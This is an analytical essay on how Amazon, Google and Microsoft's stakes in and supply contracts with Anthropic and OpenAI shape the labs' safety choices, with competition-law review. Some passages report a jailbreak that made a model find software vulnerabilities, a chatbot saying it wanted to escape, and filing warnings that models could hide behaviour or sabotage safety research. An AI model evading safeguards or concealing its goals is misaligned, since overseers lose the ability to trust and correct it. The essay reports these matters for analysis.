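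The suppliers have obligations too. Sean points out that Anthropic pays only as they deliver the capacity, so a provider that gave Anthropic's chips to its own researchers would lose the payment for them. The contracts protect Anthropic less against a provider that delivers everything on time but reserves its best engineers for its own models. Anthropic would then have to prove a serious breach or keep paying for mediocre service.

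Anthropic's contract with SpaceXAI, the AI subsidiary of SpaceX and a rival developer of models, is easier to leave. Anthropic agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on capacity through 2029, and Zinner reports that the bill should reach about $3.1 billion a month in December 2026. But after initial periods that end in January and March 2027, either company can cancel on 90 days' notice. Anthropic can therefore stop paying fairly quickly if demand falls, but it could also lose a large part of its computing power within three months if SpaceXAI wanted the chips back. SpaceX was not among the suppliers that bought Anthropic shares in November, so it has no new stake to discourage it from cancelling.

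Replacing that much capacity at short notice would be expensive. Anthropic went from an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 to a loss of $567 million in the third, after spending $5 billion on short-term computing power (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). A supplier that knows its customer would otherwise have to buy short-term capacity can ask for more in negotiations.

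Anthropic's commitments to all its suppliers total roughly $900 billion. Zinner's *Anthropic After the IPO* puts the amount due in the twelve months after September 2026 at $70.7 billion. Anthropic had $17.0 billion of revenue in the third quarter, or $68 billion at an annual rate, so it needs to grow or use its savings to pay these bills. This puts pressure on its safety decisions even if no investor contacts the company, because a lab that holds back a model for six months still owes its suppliers for the chips.

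### Money that arrives in stages

Google and Amazon have also promised Anthropic money that it can draw only when it meets certain conditions. This resembles the staged payments in biotechnology alliances, except that Google and Amazon are also Anthropic's suppliers.

Google bought about $10 billion of non-voting preferred shares in Anthropic under an agreement signed in March 2026 and promised up to $20 billion more through December 2030. Google can defer the additional money if Anthropic misses a target for revenue over the previous twelve months. Other conditions concern Anthropic's computing contracts with third parties. Google's purchase of another $10 billion of shares alongside the November listing counted toward the commitment, so Zinner puts the remainder at $10 billion.

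Amazon bought $5 billion of the same type of preferred shares under an April agreement and promised up to $15 billion more. It releases the additional money in $5 billion steps as Anthropic reaches milestones for computing capacity under their commercial contracts. According to Amazon's quarterly report, as quoted in AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, the offer expires 30 months after a "liquidity event". If the November listing was such an event, the offer expires around May 2029.

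The chipmaker AMD similarly promised up to $5 billion, tied to the delivery and use of its chips. It paid half in November and owes the rest only if Anthropic reaches further milestones.

These conditions mainly protect the investors. Google's revenue targets keep it from having to fund a failing business, while Amazon's and AMD's milestones encourage Anthropic to use their chips. Zinner describes no condition that ties the money to safety tests. A safety delay that pushed Anthropic below a revenue target could even let Google postpone its payment. Anthropic says it has historically exceeded the targets, but Rijo found that the company had blacked out the figures in the published contracts, so outsiders cannot tell how long a delay would make it miss one.

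The threat to withhold this money has become much weaker. Google's and Amazon's remaining promises total $25 billion. Even before the listing, Anthropic had $131 billion on hand, by Mowshowitz's count, and it expected to keep about $117 billion from the November share sales. It could do without both investors' remaining money for some time, but it would find their chips much harder to replace.

Amazon also holds older convertible notes, on which Anthropic still owes $6.2 billion without interest. Zinner reports that these did not convert because conversion would have taken Amazon above its 12 percent ownership cap. But Amazon can waive that cap, and Google can waive its 14.99 percent cap. The caps therefore seem to restrict the investors only as long as the investors want them to, and Amazon may be able to convert the remaining notes without selling any shares first.

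If Amazon does not convert the notes, it can collect repayment at maturity through set-off, which means keeping money it owes Anthropic under certain commercial contracts. If Anthropic were struggling, this would leave Amazon better placed than ordinary creditors, who would have to wait to be paid. The protection hardly matters for now, because the notes convert into about 1.54 billion shares at an average of roughly $4 each, and Anthropic's share price would have to fall by about 95 percent before Amazon preferred repayment.

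### Customers who buy Claude through a cloud provider

The cloud providers also control part of Anthropic's access to its customers. In the first nine months of 2026, roughly $14.7 billion of Anthropic's revenue, or 44 percent of a total of about $33.3 billion, came through their online marketplaces, which bill the customers and collect the money before passing it on to Anthropic.

A cloud provider could put pressure on Anthropic by raising its fees or giving its own models a better position in its marketplace, without restricting Anthropic's access to chips. Customers often already have their contracts, security approvals and billing with the cloud provider, so moving to Anthropic's own service takes work. Some would probably switch to another model in the same marketplace instead.

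Anthropic's best protection is that it sells through all three large cloud providers. If Amazon treated Claude badly, a determined customer could buy the same model from Google or Microsoft, and Amazon might lose some of that customer's other business. The marketplace share has also stopped rising. According to EconoTimes, it grew from 32 percent in 2024 to 47 percent in 2025, but was 44 percent in the first nine months of 2026, down from 48 percent in the same months of 2025.

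### Whether several partners weaken each one's hold

A lab with several suppliers can bargain harder over its next contract. If Amazon asks too much for new capacity, Anthropic can go to Google, and OpenAI has also been able to turn to other suppliers since its exclusive arrangement with Azure ended. In Van den Steen's model, having alternatives reduces the supplier's bargaining power, which lowers the price whether or not the supplier owns shares in the lab.

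Having another supplier does little to protect a lab that has already signed a contract with minimum payments. Anthropic's minimum payments to Amazon average roughly $11 billion a year. If Anthropic moved all that work to Google because Amazon's service was poor, it would pay Google for the new capacity and still owe Amazon the minimum payments, unless it could prove that Amazon had breached the contract.

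OpenAI's position is harder to judge because most of its computing contracts have no published cancellation terms, so it might be as tightly bound as Anthropic or much freer. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of computing contracts for OpenAI, including about $300 billion with Oracle and $250 billion with Microsoft. Microsoft, once OpenAI's only cloud provider, now has about a third of the total. Subtracting Anthropic's minimum from Amazon's $248 billion total for both labs leaves about $138 billion from OpenAI.

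A lab with many suppliers can also be less independent than it looks, because several of them may rely on one chip designer. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts eighteen ties between Anthropic and its suppliers, investors and hosts, with an investment and a supply contract from the same company counted separately. Anthropic expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion between 2028 and 2031 on capacity that uses Google's TPU chips, and Google is only one of the companies providing it. If Google changed its priorities for making those chips, Anthropic could have trouble with several suppliers at once.

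Investors have more choices too. Amazon sells both Claude and OpenAI's products and owns shares in both labs, so it would lose less from a quarrel with either than it would have in 2024. When every company has alternatives, each can more easily refuse a partner's demands but has less reason to make sacrifices for that partner.

On balance, the dependence protects both sides from a sudden break, but it protects them unequally from other harm. Amazon and Google have firm contracts that stop Anthropic from taking its business elsewhere, as long as Anthropic can pay. Anthropic has large cash reserves and three sales channels, but it is less protected against slow or grudging service. OpenAI has gained more freedom than Microsoft since October 2025, although the licence and capped revenue share limit Microsoft's losses. If a lab ran out of money, its suppliers might accept lower payments rather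 than force it into bankruptcy, because bankruptcy would leave them with data centres to fill in a bad market. This would protect the lab as a business without making its models safer.

### Shares that an investor can sell

A minority stake is a stronger safeguard when the investor cannot sell it. If Amazon could earn $1 billion by diverting chips from Anthropic, but doing so would cut Anthropic's value by $8 billion, Amazon's 14.6 percent stake would lose about $1.17 billion and the diversion would be unprofitable. If Amazon sold half the stake first, it would lose only $584 million and the diversion would be profitable.

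The November listing made such a sale easier, since Amazon no longer has to find a private buyer. The rules for Class N stock also help, because the shares generally gain votes when an unaffiliated investor buys them. By contrast, Bayer's contract with Millennium limited how many shares Bayer could sell each year.

Still, Amazon could not sell its whole stake quickly. It owns 1.94 billion shares, while Anthropic and its selling shareholders sold only 1.127 billion in the public offering. A rapid sale on that scale would drive down the price and alert Anthropic that something was wrong. Microsoft's OpenAI shares are probably harder to sell because OpenAI is not listed, which gives Microsoft a somewhat stronger reason not to harm OpenAI.

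The table compares what each company could lose. The amounts should not be added together, because a share's value already reflects expected sales and a supplier's revenue is much larger than its profit. Amazon's notes are valued at the $83 offer price, and Amazon's and Google's shares are valued at the closing price on 20 November 2026.

| Partnership | What the investor could lose | What the lab could lose | What the contracts keep in place | Main sources |
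|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and OpenAI | Shares worth roughly $230 billion if it still owns 27%; revenue of $10 billion in the quarter to September 2026 | Its primary cloud provider; sales through Azure | Microsoft's licence to 2032; capped revenue share to 2030 | Bishop; Microsoft |
| Amazon and Anthropic | Shares worth about $172 billion; notes worth about $128 billion if converted; at least $110.0 billion of sales | Trainium chips; up to $15 billion of funding; marketplace sales | Minimum payments to 2036, unless Amazon commits a serious breach | Zinner; Sean |
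| Google and Anthropic | Shares worth about $157 billion; at least $121.3 billion of sales | TPU chips; up to $10 billion of funding; marketplace sales | Minimum payments to 2033, unless Google commits a serious breach | Zinner; Sean |
| Microsoft and Anthropic | Shares of undisclosed total value; at least $44.9 billion of sales | Azure capacity; marketplace sales | Minimum payments to 2033, except for capacity Microsoft never delivers | Zinner; Sean |
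| Amazon and OpenAI | Shares that cost $50 billion; about $138 billion of sales | Trainium chips; Frontier's only outside cloud distributor | Unclear, because the cancellation terms are not public | Amazon; AIStockWire |

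## What investors did when safety and revenue conflicted

Amazon, Google and Microsoft cannot vote on a lab's safety decisions, but they can still influence those decisions by calling the chief executive, lobbying officials, or deciding for themselves how to use a model that runs in their own data centres.

If owning a stake leads an investor to defend a lab's safety commitments, the investor should support them even when they reduce the lab's sales. An investor that ignores the commitments would act only when something threatened its shares or its supply of models. An investor that opposes them would ask for earlier releases or looser limits, particularly for models it builds into its own products.

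These kinds of behaviour are hard to tell apart when safety and profit favour the same decision. An investor that helps a lab fight a government ban may care about the lab's principles or only about its share price. The most informative cases are those where the lab or the investor could earn more by being less careful.

### Microsoft and the Deployment Safety Board

In 2021 Microsoft and OpenAI set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review powerful models before release. Microsoft (2023) described the board's work in a paper for the UK's AI Safety Summit. The companies agreed on capability levels that would trigger a review, either before a model's first release or before its use in a later product. Their staff then documented how they had identified, measured and reduced the model's risks, including through tests in which people tried to make it misbehave. By October 2023 the board had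 reviewed several models this way, among them GPT-4. Microsoft ran a separate safety review of how each model worked inside a product.

Microsoft did not name the board's members, so it is unclear how many each company chose or whether either side could block a release.

In 2022 Microsoft quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India without going through the board and against OpenAI's advice, according to a New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, as summarised in Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. Microsoft first denied that the test used GPT-4 and later confirmed it. In 2023 it had told Semafor only that it began testing a chat feature in India in late 2020, based on "earlier models".

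Microsoft may have missed an early warning from the test. A user in India complained in November 2022 of hostile replies from the chatbot (Fortune, 2023), though it is unclear which model produced them. Three months later, the New York Times put a similar exchange on its front page, in which the chatbot declared its love for the columnist Kevin Roose and said it wanted to escape from the search engine.

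OpenAI urged Microsoft to go slowly in building GPT-4 into Bing, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Microsoft went ahead despite OpenAI's warning that it might take time to reduce the inaccurate and strange responses.

In these episodes the lab was more cautious than the investor, which went ahead anyway. Microsoft's incentives help explain why. It kept the full benefit of any users Bing won from Google, but shared any damage to OpenAI's reputation with the lab's other owners. A joint board could have offset this incentive only if Microsoft had to wait for its approval, and Microsoft evidently did not wait in India.

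The lab faced a similar accusation at the 2026 trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit, where Musk's lawyer alleged that Sam Altman had released a later model, GPT-4 Turbo, without a safety review and falsely told others that it didn't need one. An expert witness on nonprofit governance said no board could accept such conduct, if it had happened (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). The jury sided with OpenAI, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026), so the claim remains an allegation.

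It is not clear whether the Deployment Safety Board still exists. In 2023, Microsoft expected it to "evolve over time." By the time it published its *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report*, Microsoft had its own deployment safety process for generative AI, which could operate without a joint board.

In an earlier case, an investor weakened a safety commitment more directly. OpenAI's charter contained a "merge and assist" clause, under which the lab would stop competing with another company that came closer to building AGI safely and put its resources behind that company. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, made this clause his top safety demand when Microsoft invested in 2019. Tech Brew, also drawing on the New Yorker's investigation, reports that as the deal closed, he discovered Microsoft had obtained a veto over any such merger.

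Microsoft had an obvious financial reason to want the veto, since without it OpenAI could have handed work that Microsoft had paid for to a competitor such as Google. But the veto also removed some of the public's protection, because OpenAI could no longer promise to drop out of a dangerous race without Microsoft's consent. Microsoft bargained for this right but never had to decide whether to use it, so it is unclear what it would have done in an emergency.

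### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The US Department of Defense wanted AI companies to let it use their models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic insisted on exceptions for autonomous weapons and the surveillance of American citizens. Defense officials said the exceptions were unnecessary because those uses were already illegal. In late February 2026, talks broke down, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to designate the company a supply-chain risk.

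The contract was worth about $200 million, or 1 percent of Anthropic's annual revenue, but the designation threatened far more. According to Reuters' *Big tech group supports Anthropic in Pentagon fight* (2026), Hegseth said that government contractors would have to stop using Anthropic's technology in every part of their business. Anthropic replied that he had no legal power over work outside defence contracts. Its revenue was then running at $19 billion a year, and about 80 percent of that, or roughly $15 billion, came from business customers, the kind that the designation might frighten away.

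Amazon's public support for Anthropic was indirect. On 4 March the Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Amazon and Nvidia, sent a letter expressing concern about a supply-chain designation "in response to a procurement dispute." The letter did not name Anthropic or take a position on weapons or surveillance.

Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, seems to have offered Anthropic less support in private. *Anthropic's investors don't have its back in its fight with the Pentagon* (Albergotti, 2026) cites two people briefed on a meeting between Jassy and Hegseth, who said that Anthropic came up and Jassy declined to take the lab's side. Jassy also discussed the dispute with Amodei, but neither has disclosed what Jassy advised.

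Amazon had large commercial interests on both sides. Anthropic was the largest user of Amazon's Trainium chips and had reached its classified customers through Amazon's cloud. But Amazon also sells directly to the government, and it had just agreed to invest $50 billion in OpenAI. On the same day as that investment, OpenAI announced a classified contract with the Pentagon. If military work moved from Anthropic to OpenAI, Amazon would still own part of the lab doing it.

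However, some investors may have stayed quiet to help Anthropic. One told Albergotti that speaking up might inflame the administration, and another said that Anthropic had asked it to say nothing. If Amazon received the same request, we can infer little from its public silence about what it thought of the limits. Jassy's reported answer to Hegseth is harder to explain this way, since he could have supported Anthropic in that meeting without publicity.

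The venture capital firms Lightspeed and Iconiq contacted Anthropic's executives and discussed possible solutions with other investors. Some investors also called people they knew in the administration. Reuters found that these efforts focused on avoiding a ban on Anthropic's products among all Pentagon contractors, which would have hurt sales and the planned stock market listing. Several investors were annoyed with Amodei for antagonising officials, and one person briefed on the matter called it "an ego and diplomacy problem." But some also thought he could not give in without alienating employees and customers drawn by his stance. This argument for keeping the limits depends on their commercial value and would no longer hold if customers stopped caring about them.

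Mathews (2026), in *Anthropic's investors could be the key to ending its Pentagon standoff*, interviewed six people who had invested in the lab and found them divided. J.D. Russell of Alpha Funds respected Anthropic's position but thought the company had to be realistic about adversaries with fewer constraints. Jacques Tohme of Amerocap disagreed with Anthropic's position. Patrick Hable of 3 Comma Capital expected the dispute to help the company, and said Amodei had done the right thing even if it did not. Hable gave the clearest support for the limits even at a financial cost, but he is a small investor with little influence over the company.

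OpenAI, a competitor that owns no shares in Anthropic, defended it more openly than Amazon did. Connie LaRossa, who works on OpenAI's national security policy, said publicly that the company had the same red lines as Anthropic and was working to have the designation removed. OpenAI had reason to fear the precedent, and it had less to lose by supporting Anthropic after winning the contract. Still, owning a large stake was evidently neither necessary nor sufficient for a company to defend Anthropic in public.

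By 5 March Amodei had resumed talks with the Pentagon, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Reopens Talks with Pentagon After AI Safety Feud* (2026). No evidence links the talks to pressure from investors, and Anthropic did not drop its limits. A federal district court largely sided with the company in August, but a divided appeals court upheld the designation in September, and Anthropic was still fighting it in October. Holders of non-voting stock could not have forced Anthropic to settle, which is some evidence that its share structure did more to protect the limits than its shareholders did.

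Reuters, Albergotti and Mathews all wrote about the dispute in the first week of March, before it reached court, and none reported a position for Google or Microsoft.

### Amazon's report on Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of its most powerful model. Fable 5, for general use, had strong safeguards against hacking, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to selected organisations that secure software. Amazon's researchers found a jailbreak, a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards, and used it to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities. A shareholder protecting its investment would normally avoid doing this.

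On the evening of 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share the finding, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government's crackdown* (Sultan, Nellis and Bensinger, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said Jassy was among the technology leaders who raised concerns that week. At least five other companies also called. The next day the government barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked at Anthropic, from using either model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* notes that the order gave no details of the security concern. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone. Most users did not regain access to Fable 5 until 1 July.

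As a shareholder and a seller of Claude, Amazon had an interest in keeping the model on sale. Anthropic was valued at $380 billion in its last funding round before the shutdown that Mathews reports. At that valuation, each 1 percent fall in the company's value would have cost a 15 percent shareholder $570 million. Amazon may have expected a quiet repair instead of a shutdown, but telling officials was a risky way to get the repair.

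Amazon has not explained its motives. A spokesperson said only that governments often seek its advice on security risks and that it does not discuss the details. Amazon may have worried that attackers might exploit its cloud customers' software. It also supplies the government and builds competing models, which gave it other reasons to call. Five other companies also called, which suggests that Amazon was not alone in its concern, though some of them may also have been Anthropic's rivals.

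How much safety the public gained is also disputed. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's own Opus 4.8, could find the same vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had obtained working attack code for one vulnerability, and every model Anthropic tried could reproduce it. Katie Moussouris, a security specialist who Anthropic showed the research to, told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions people need to ask to defend their own software. A source familiar with the government's thinking replied that Anthropic had dismissed the problem as isolated when it should have fixed it or paused access.

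Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It blocks the reported technique more than 99 percent of the time, but it also blocks more harmless coding and debugging requests than before. The report from Amazon, an investor, therefore led Anthropic to tighten its safeguards rather than loosen them, despite the inconvenience to customers.

Amazon, Google and Microsoft have since joined Anthropic in drafting a common scale for the severity of jailbreaks. It would score how much a jailbreak adds to what attackers can already do, how many kinds of attack it allows, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to find. All three take part as members of Project Glasswing, Anthropic's software security programme, so owning shares may have had little to do with it.

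No public evidence shows a large investor asking either lab to weaken or delay a specific safety measure in 2025 or 2026, or funding one as a condition of its investment. This is weak evidence of restraint, because a phone call asking a lab to release a model sooner would become public only if someone who knew about it told a reporter or a court ordered the company to disclose it.

These episodes are too few to show how investors usually behave, and most of them involve either Amazon or Microsoft. They became public through leaks or because they ended badly, so they probably over-represent conflict. Nobody can observe what Amazon would have done without its shares. The cases still show that Amazon's stake did not reliably make it defend Anthropic's limits, and did not stop it from taking a step that interrupted Anthropic's sales. The investors' other roles, as sellers of the models, suppliers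 to the government and competitors, explain their conduct at least as well as their shareholdings do.

### What Anthropic tells its shareholders about safety and profit

Anthropic has a public benefit duty and warned that its structure could lower the value of its stock, so investors had fair notice that safety might cost them money. An investor that bought shares in November 2026 could hardly claim that a safety delay had broken a promise.

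Anthropic did not promise to accept any particular loss. Mowshowitz thinks the company plays down the danger of its technology and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound as much like a normal business as possible. On his reading, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators unilaterally but will slow development only if the whole industry does. He also thinks Anthropic is telling investors that it will lose to its rivals unless AI takes over the work of improving AI.

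That plan makes another of the company's warnings more serious. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Claude already does a growing share of Anthropic's research, including its safety research. Anthropic warns that a model with the wrong goals could undermine that work or corrupt the training of later models. It adds that it may become less able to measure whether its models have the right goals, because they have become better at hiding their behaviour.

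Anthropic also tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity." A disaster could be too large for the entire insurance industry to cover. Most of the people it would harm own no Anthropic shares and never agreed to the risk.

### Harm to people outside the deal

Shareholders have limited liability, so they can lose their investment but normally do not have to pay the company's debts. If an accident did $2 trillion of damage and bankrupted Anthropic, Amazon would lose shares that were worth about $172 billion in November. The victims could claim against whatever Anthropic had left, but not against Amazon merely because it was a shareholder.

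Suppose releasing a model early would raise Anthropic's value by $3 billion but add a 1 in 500 chance of that accident. The expected harm to outsiders is $4 billion, more than the gain. But Amazon's 14.6 percent share of the gain is $438 million, while its expected loss from a 1 in 500 chance of losing its shares is only about $344 million. As a shareholder, Amazon would come out about $94 million ahead.

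The shares do provide some protection. If the chance of an accident were higher than about 1 in 390, the shareholders would expect to lose money and would want to wait. If only the harm to outsiders is counted, waiting is worthwhile once the chance exceeds about 1 in 670. Between those two figures, the early release benefits shareholders and harms everyone else. The gap widens as the possible accident gets worse. If the damage were $20 trillion, waiting would be worthwhile at odds as low as 1 in 6,700, but the shareholders' threshold would not change.

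A larger stake does not solve this problem. If Amazon converted its notes and held 23.6 percent, its share of the gain and its possible loss would grow in the same proportion, so it would still favour the early release. A larger stake helps in a hold-up because the investor owns more of the company it might harm. But an early release might harm outsiders, and owning more of the company would not give Amazon a stake in their welfare.

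A serious accident could also damage the rest of the investor's business, which is much larger than its holding in the lab. Cloud customers who bought Claude through Amazon might sue or leave. Governments might restrict all advanced models and the data centres that run them. In the example, Amazon would prefer to wait if it expected the accident to cost its other businesses more than about $47 billion, because a 1 in 500 chance of losing that much would cancel its $94 million advantage from not waiting. A loss that large is quite plausible for a company of Amazon's size after a $2 trillion disaster.

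This is a good reason to expect some caution from large investors, but most of that caution does not come from the stake. A disaster that shut down data centres would hurt Amazon whether or not it owned shares in the lab responsible. In the example, the shares make Amazon less cautious. Without them it would gain nothing from the early release, so any loss to its other businesses would be enough to make it prefer to wait. With a 23.6 percent stake, Amazon would prefer to wait only if the expected damage to those businesses exceeded about $76 billion, instead of $47 billion.

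The fear of wider damage also makes investors cautious only about accidents that executives expect and that people could trace to a particular model. Thousands of small frauds committed with an AI system might do great harm without affecting the investor's sales. An investor may also earn enough from releasing a model early in its own products to accept the risk to those products. Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing against OpenAI's advice, even though Bing carried Microsoft's name and any embarrassment would fall on Microsoft first.

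## How competition law shapes the stakes and the sharing of information

Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic carry no vote, and Microsoft gave up its observer seat at OpenAI. The labs wanted to stay independent, and the investors had a legal reason to accept these limits, because competition authorities worry more about a shareholder that can influence a rival than about one that only shares in the gains.

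Competition authorities find these stakes hard to judge because the same money can strengthen or weaken competition. Anthropic needed billions of dollars and scarce chips to compete with Google's Gemini, and few companies besides the large cloud providers could supply both. But an investor that builds its own models could use its position to learn a lab's plans or to keep the lab's models off other clouds.

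Andrew Ferguson, then a member of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), described a dilemma in his *Concurring and Dissenting Statement* (2025). He thought AI might be the most serious challenge yet to the largest technology companies, so the FTC had to stop them from weakening that challenge by controlling AI labs. He also warned that rushing to regulate could stifle the technology or drive it abroad.

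### What the Federal Trade Commission found

The FTC and the Department of Justice enforce US competition law. Section 6(b) of the FTC Act lets the FTC order companies to answer questions and produce documents even if it does not suspect them of breaking the law. In January 2024 it sent such orders to Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent company, Alphabet. A year later all five commissioners voted to publish the staff's findings, according to the FTC.

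The FTC's *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Anthropic's partnerships with Amazon and Google. The staff removed or anonymised confidential details, so many findings concern "at least one" partnership without naming it.

The investors' shares and revenue-sharing rights let them profit from a lab's growth, and some of the companies thought a full takeover was possible. At least one investor's executives could consult with or advise the lab, and at least one investor received advance notice of important decisions. Reid Hoffman sat on the boards of Microsoft and OpenAI at the same time for more than three years, until he left OpenAI's board in 2023.

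Some contracts gave the investor equal or preferential treatment. In at least one partnership, the lab could not release a model through its own service before launching it on the investor's cloud, and could not offer its direct customers a substantially better model. Such a term might also make it harder for a lab to release a new model cautiously by trying it out on its own customers before selling it more widely.

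The labs had promised to spend much of the money they received on their investors' cloud services, which the staff called "circular spending". One provider noted that if the lab it had invested in ran out of money, it could still recover what it had spent on the data centres, then resell the capacity or use it internally. A provider that expects to lose little from a lab's failure has less reason to treat the lab well.

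The findings about information sharing are the most worrying for the labs. One investor could see weekly revenue trends, and one called its partnership a "multi-year crystal ball" for future infrastructure needs. At least one planned to train its own models on the output of its partner's models, and at least one regarded its partnership as a bridge until its own model was competitive. In at least one partnership, engineers from one company worked inside the other, and a respondent described them as the main way of transferring know-how. An AI lab that keeps competing investors out of the boardroom, as biotechnology firms did to protect their secrets, can still give away much of that knowledge through its engineers and contracts.

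In the report's section on possible consequences, the staff named three areas to watch: access to chips and talent, the cost of switching providers, and the investors' access to sensitive information. In 2023, for example, one provider wrote that it could not supply chips to a growing number of start-ups that needed them for short periods. OpenAI was apparently still moving its systems to Azure 17 months after it agreed to do so. The staff did not assess whether the partnerships had harmed competition.

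Ferguson voted to publish the report but objected to that part. He argued that a quick study of three partnerships could not support predictions about the whole industry, and that readers should skip the section or read it with "tremendous skepticism". Commissioner Melissa Holyoak joined his dissent. His objection to the predictions is fair, but it does not affect what the staff found in the contracts and internal documents.

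Ferguson became the FTC's chair a few days later, and no public lawsuit against any of the three investments seems to have followed. In a blog post published with the report, FTC staff asked how cloud providers share information between their investment, cloud and AI development teams. The answer would show whether an investor's model builders benefit from what its cloud engineers learn about a lab.

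### Three British decisions

The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) can review a partnership as a merger only if one company has gained enough control over the other and the business is large enough. The lowest level that counts is material influence, the ability to sway a company's commercial policy, for example by vetoing proposals. A company with de facto control can determine that policy, even without a majority of the votes.

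The size test in 2024 required the lab to have UK turnover above £70 million, or the two companies together to supply at least 25 percent of some product or service in the UK. The CMA also has to act within four months of the deal or of learning the important facts about it. Its cases on Amazon's and Google's stakes in Anthropic and Microsoft's stake in OpenAI all ended at this preliminary stage, so it never decided whether any of them harmed competition.

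| Partnership | Date of decision | Finding on control | Why the CMA went no further |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic | 27 September 2024 | Left undecided | Anthropic's UK turnover and the companies' combined market share were too small |
| Google and Anthropic | 19 November 2024 | No material influence | Google had not gained enough influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI | 5 March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but not de facto control | Microsoft's level of control had not risen |

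The CMA decided *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) on size alone. Amazon had the right to consult with Anthropic's managers and advise them on significant business issues. The CMA thought such rights could in principle contribute to material influence, but it did not have to decide whether Amazon's did.

*Alphabet Inc.'s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024), a decision by the CMA, examined Google's rights as an investor in Anthropic. Google had non-voting shares and consultation rights, but no right to a board seat. Its rights gave it less influence because other investors had comparable ones and might want different things from Anthropic. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon and raised money from many sources. The CMA read many internal documents and found that most contact between Google and Anthropic was technical.

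The CMA opened the Microsoft case after Sam Altman's return to OpenAI in November 2023, because it suspected Microsoft had gone from influencing OpenAI to controlling it. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) describes Microsoft as "an influential actor, rather than a driver" of those events. The CMA thought Altman might not have returned without Microsoft's support, but Microsoft had little direct contact with OpenAI's directors, and its part in choosing their replacements was not decisive.

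The same investigation showed how an investor can restrain a lab without votes. In early 2023, OpenAI approached Microsoft about working with a company whose software competed with a Microsoft product. The collaboration did not go ahead, and the other company built its product by buying ordinary access to OpenAI's models. The CMA redacted much of the detail, but concluded that Microsoft used its influence to try to align OpenAI's plans with its own.

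Earlier contracts had even let Microsoft appoint a director to OpenAI's nonprofit. It never used that right, which disappeared from the 2023 agreements.

Several facts counted against a finding of de facto control. OpenAI had raised money from new investors, made deals that did not suit Microsoft and, in January 2025, gained more freedom to buy computing power elsewhere. Microsoft therefore made a full investigation less likely by loosening its hold on OpenAI.

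The CMA formally launched its inquiry on 4 March 2025 and announced the decision the next day. TechRadar's *UK regulator clears Microsoft's $13bn deal with OpenAI after lengthy delay* reports that critics suspected the government had pressed regulators to put economic growth first. Rosa Curling of the campaign group Foxglove thought large technology companies had persuaded the prime minister to weaken the CMA. The one-day inquiry is poor evidence for this, since the CMA had already been gathering information for 15 months.

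The time limit on merger review is a clearer weakness, because an investor that gains influence over a small lab can keep that influence after the lab becomes important. Microsoft gained material influence over OpenAI in 2019, when OpenAI sold nothing in the UK, and by 2023 the CMA was too late to review the change.

Anthropic can no longer rely on being too small for UK merger review. Parliament has raised the turnover threshold to £100 million, but Anthropic would pass it if the UK accounted for 0.4 percent of the lab's $33.3 billion revenue in the first nine months of 2026. If Amazon or Google acquired new rights over the lab, the CMA's power to review the deal would probably depend on whether those rights gave the investor material influence.

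### American rules on shares and directors

In the US, Section 7 of the Clayton Act applies without any minimum level of control. It prohibits a company from buying any amount of another's shares if the effect may be to lessen competition substantially. It exempts shares that a buyer holds solely as an investment and does not use to reduce competition.

A case under this law resembles Amazon's position. The chemical company du Pont bought 23 percent of General Motors between 1917 and 1919 and sold the carmaker much of its paint and fabric. In 1957 the Supreme Court ruled that the stake broke the law because it could give du Pont an unfair advantage over other suppliers. A lower court then let du Pont keep the shares but took away most of its votes. The Supreme Court rejected that solution in 1961 and required du Pont to sell the shares.

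Non-voting shares therefore reduce the legal risk without removing it. The 2023 merger guidelines from the FTC and the Justice Department list three ways a partial stake can harm competition: the holder may influence the other company, compete less hard against it, or learn its secrets. Giving up voting rights mainly addresses the first of these.

The Hart-Scott-Rodino Act also requires companies to report large purchases of voting shares to the government in advance. The usual threshold was $126.4 million in 2025, far below the size of these investments. But investors generally do not have to report buying non-voting shares, or to report convertible notes until they exchange them for voting stock.

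A buyer of voting shares can avoid reporting the purchase if it owns no more than 10 percent of the company's voting shares and is purely passive, meaning it does not intend to take part in the company's basic business decisions. Regulators have long treated nominating a director, or competing with the company, as a sign that an investor is not passive. Amazon and Google compete with Anthropic, so they would have trouble using this exemption. In 2016 the investment firm ValueAct paid $11 million to settle a case over its claim to be passive while it planned to influence a merger between Halliburton and Baker Hughes, two oil services companies.

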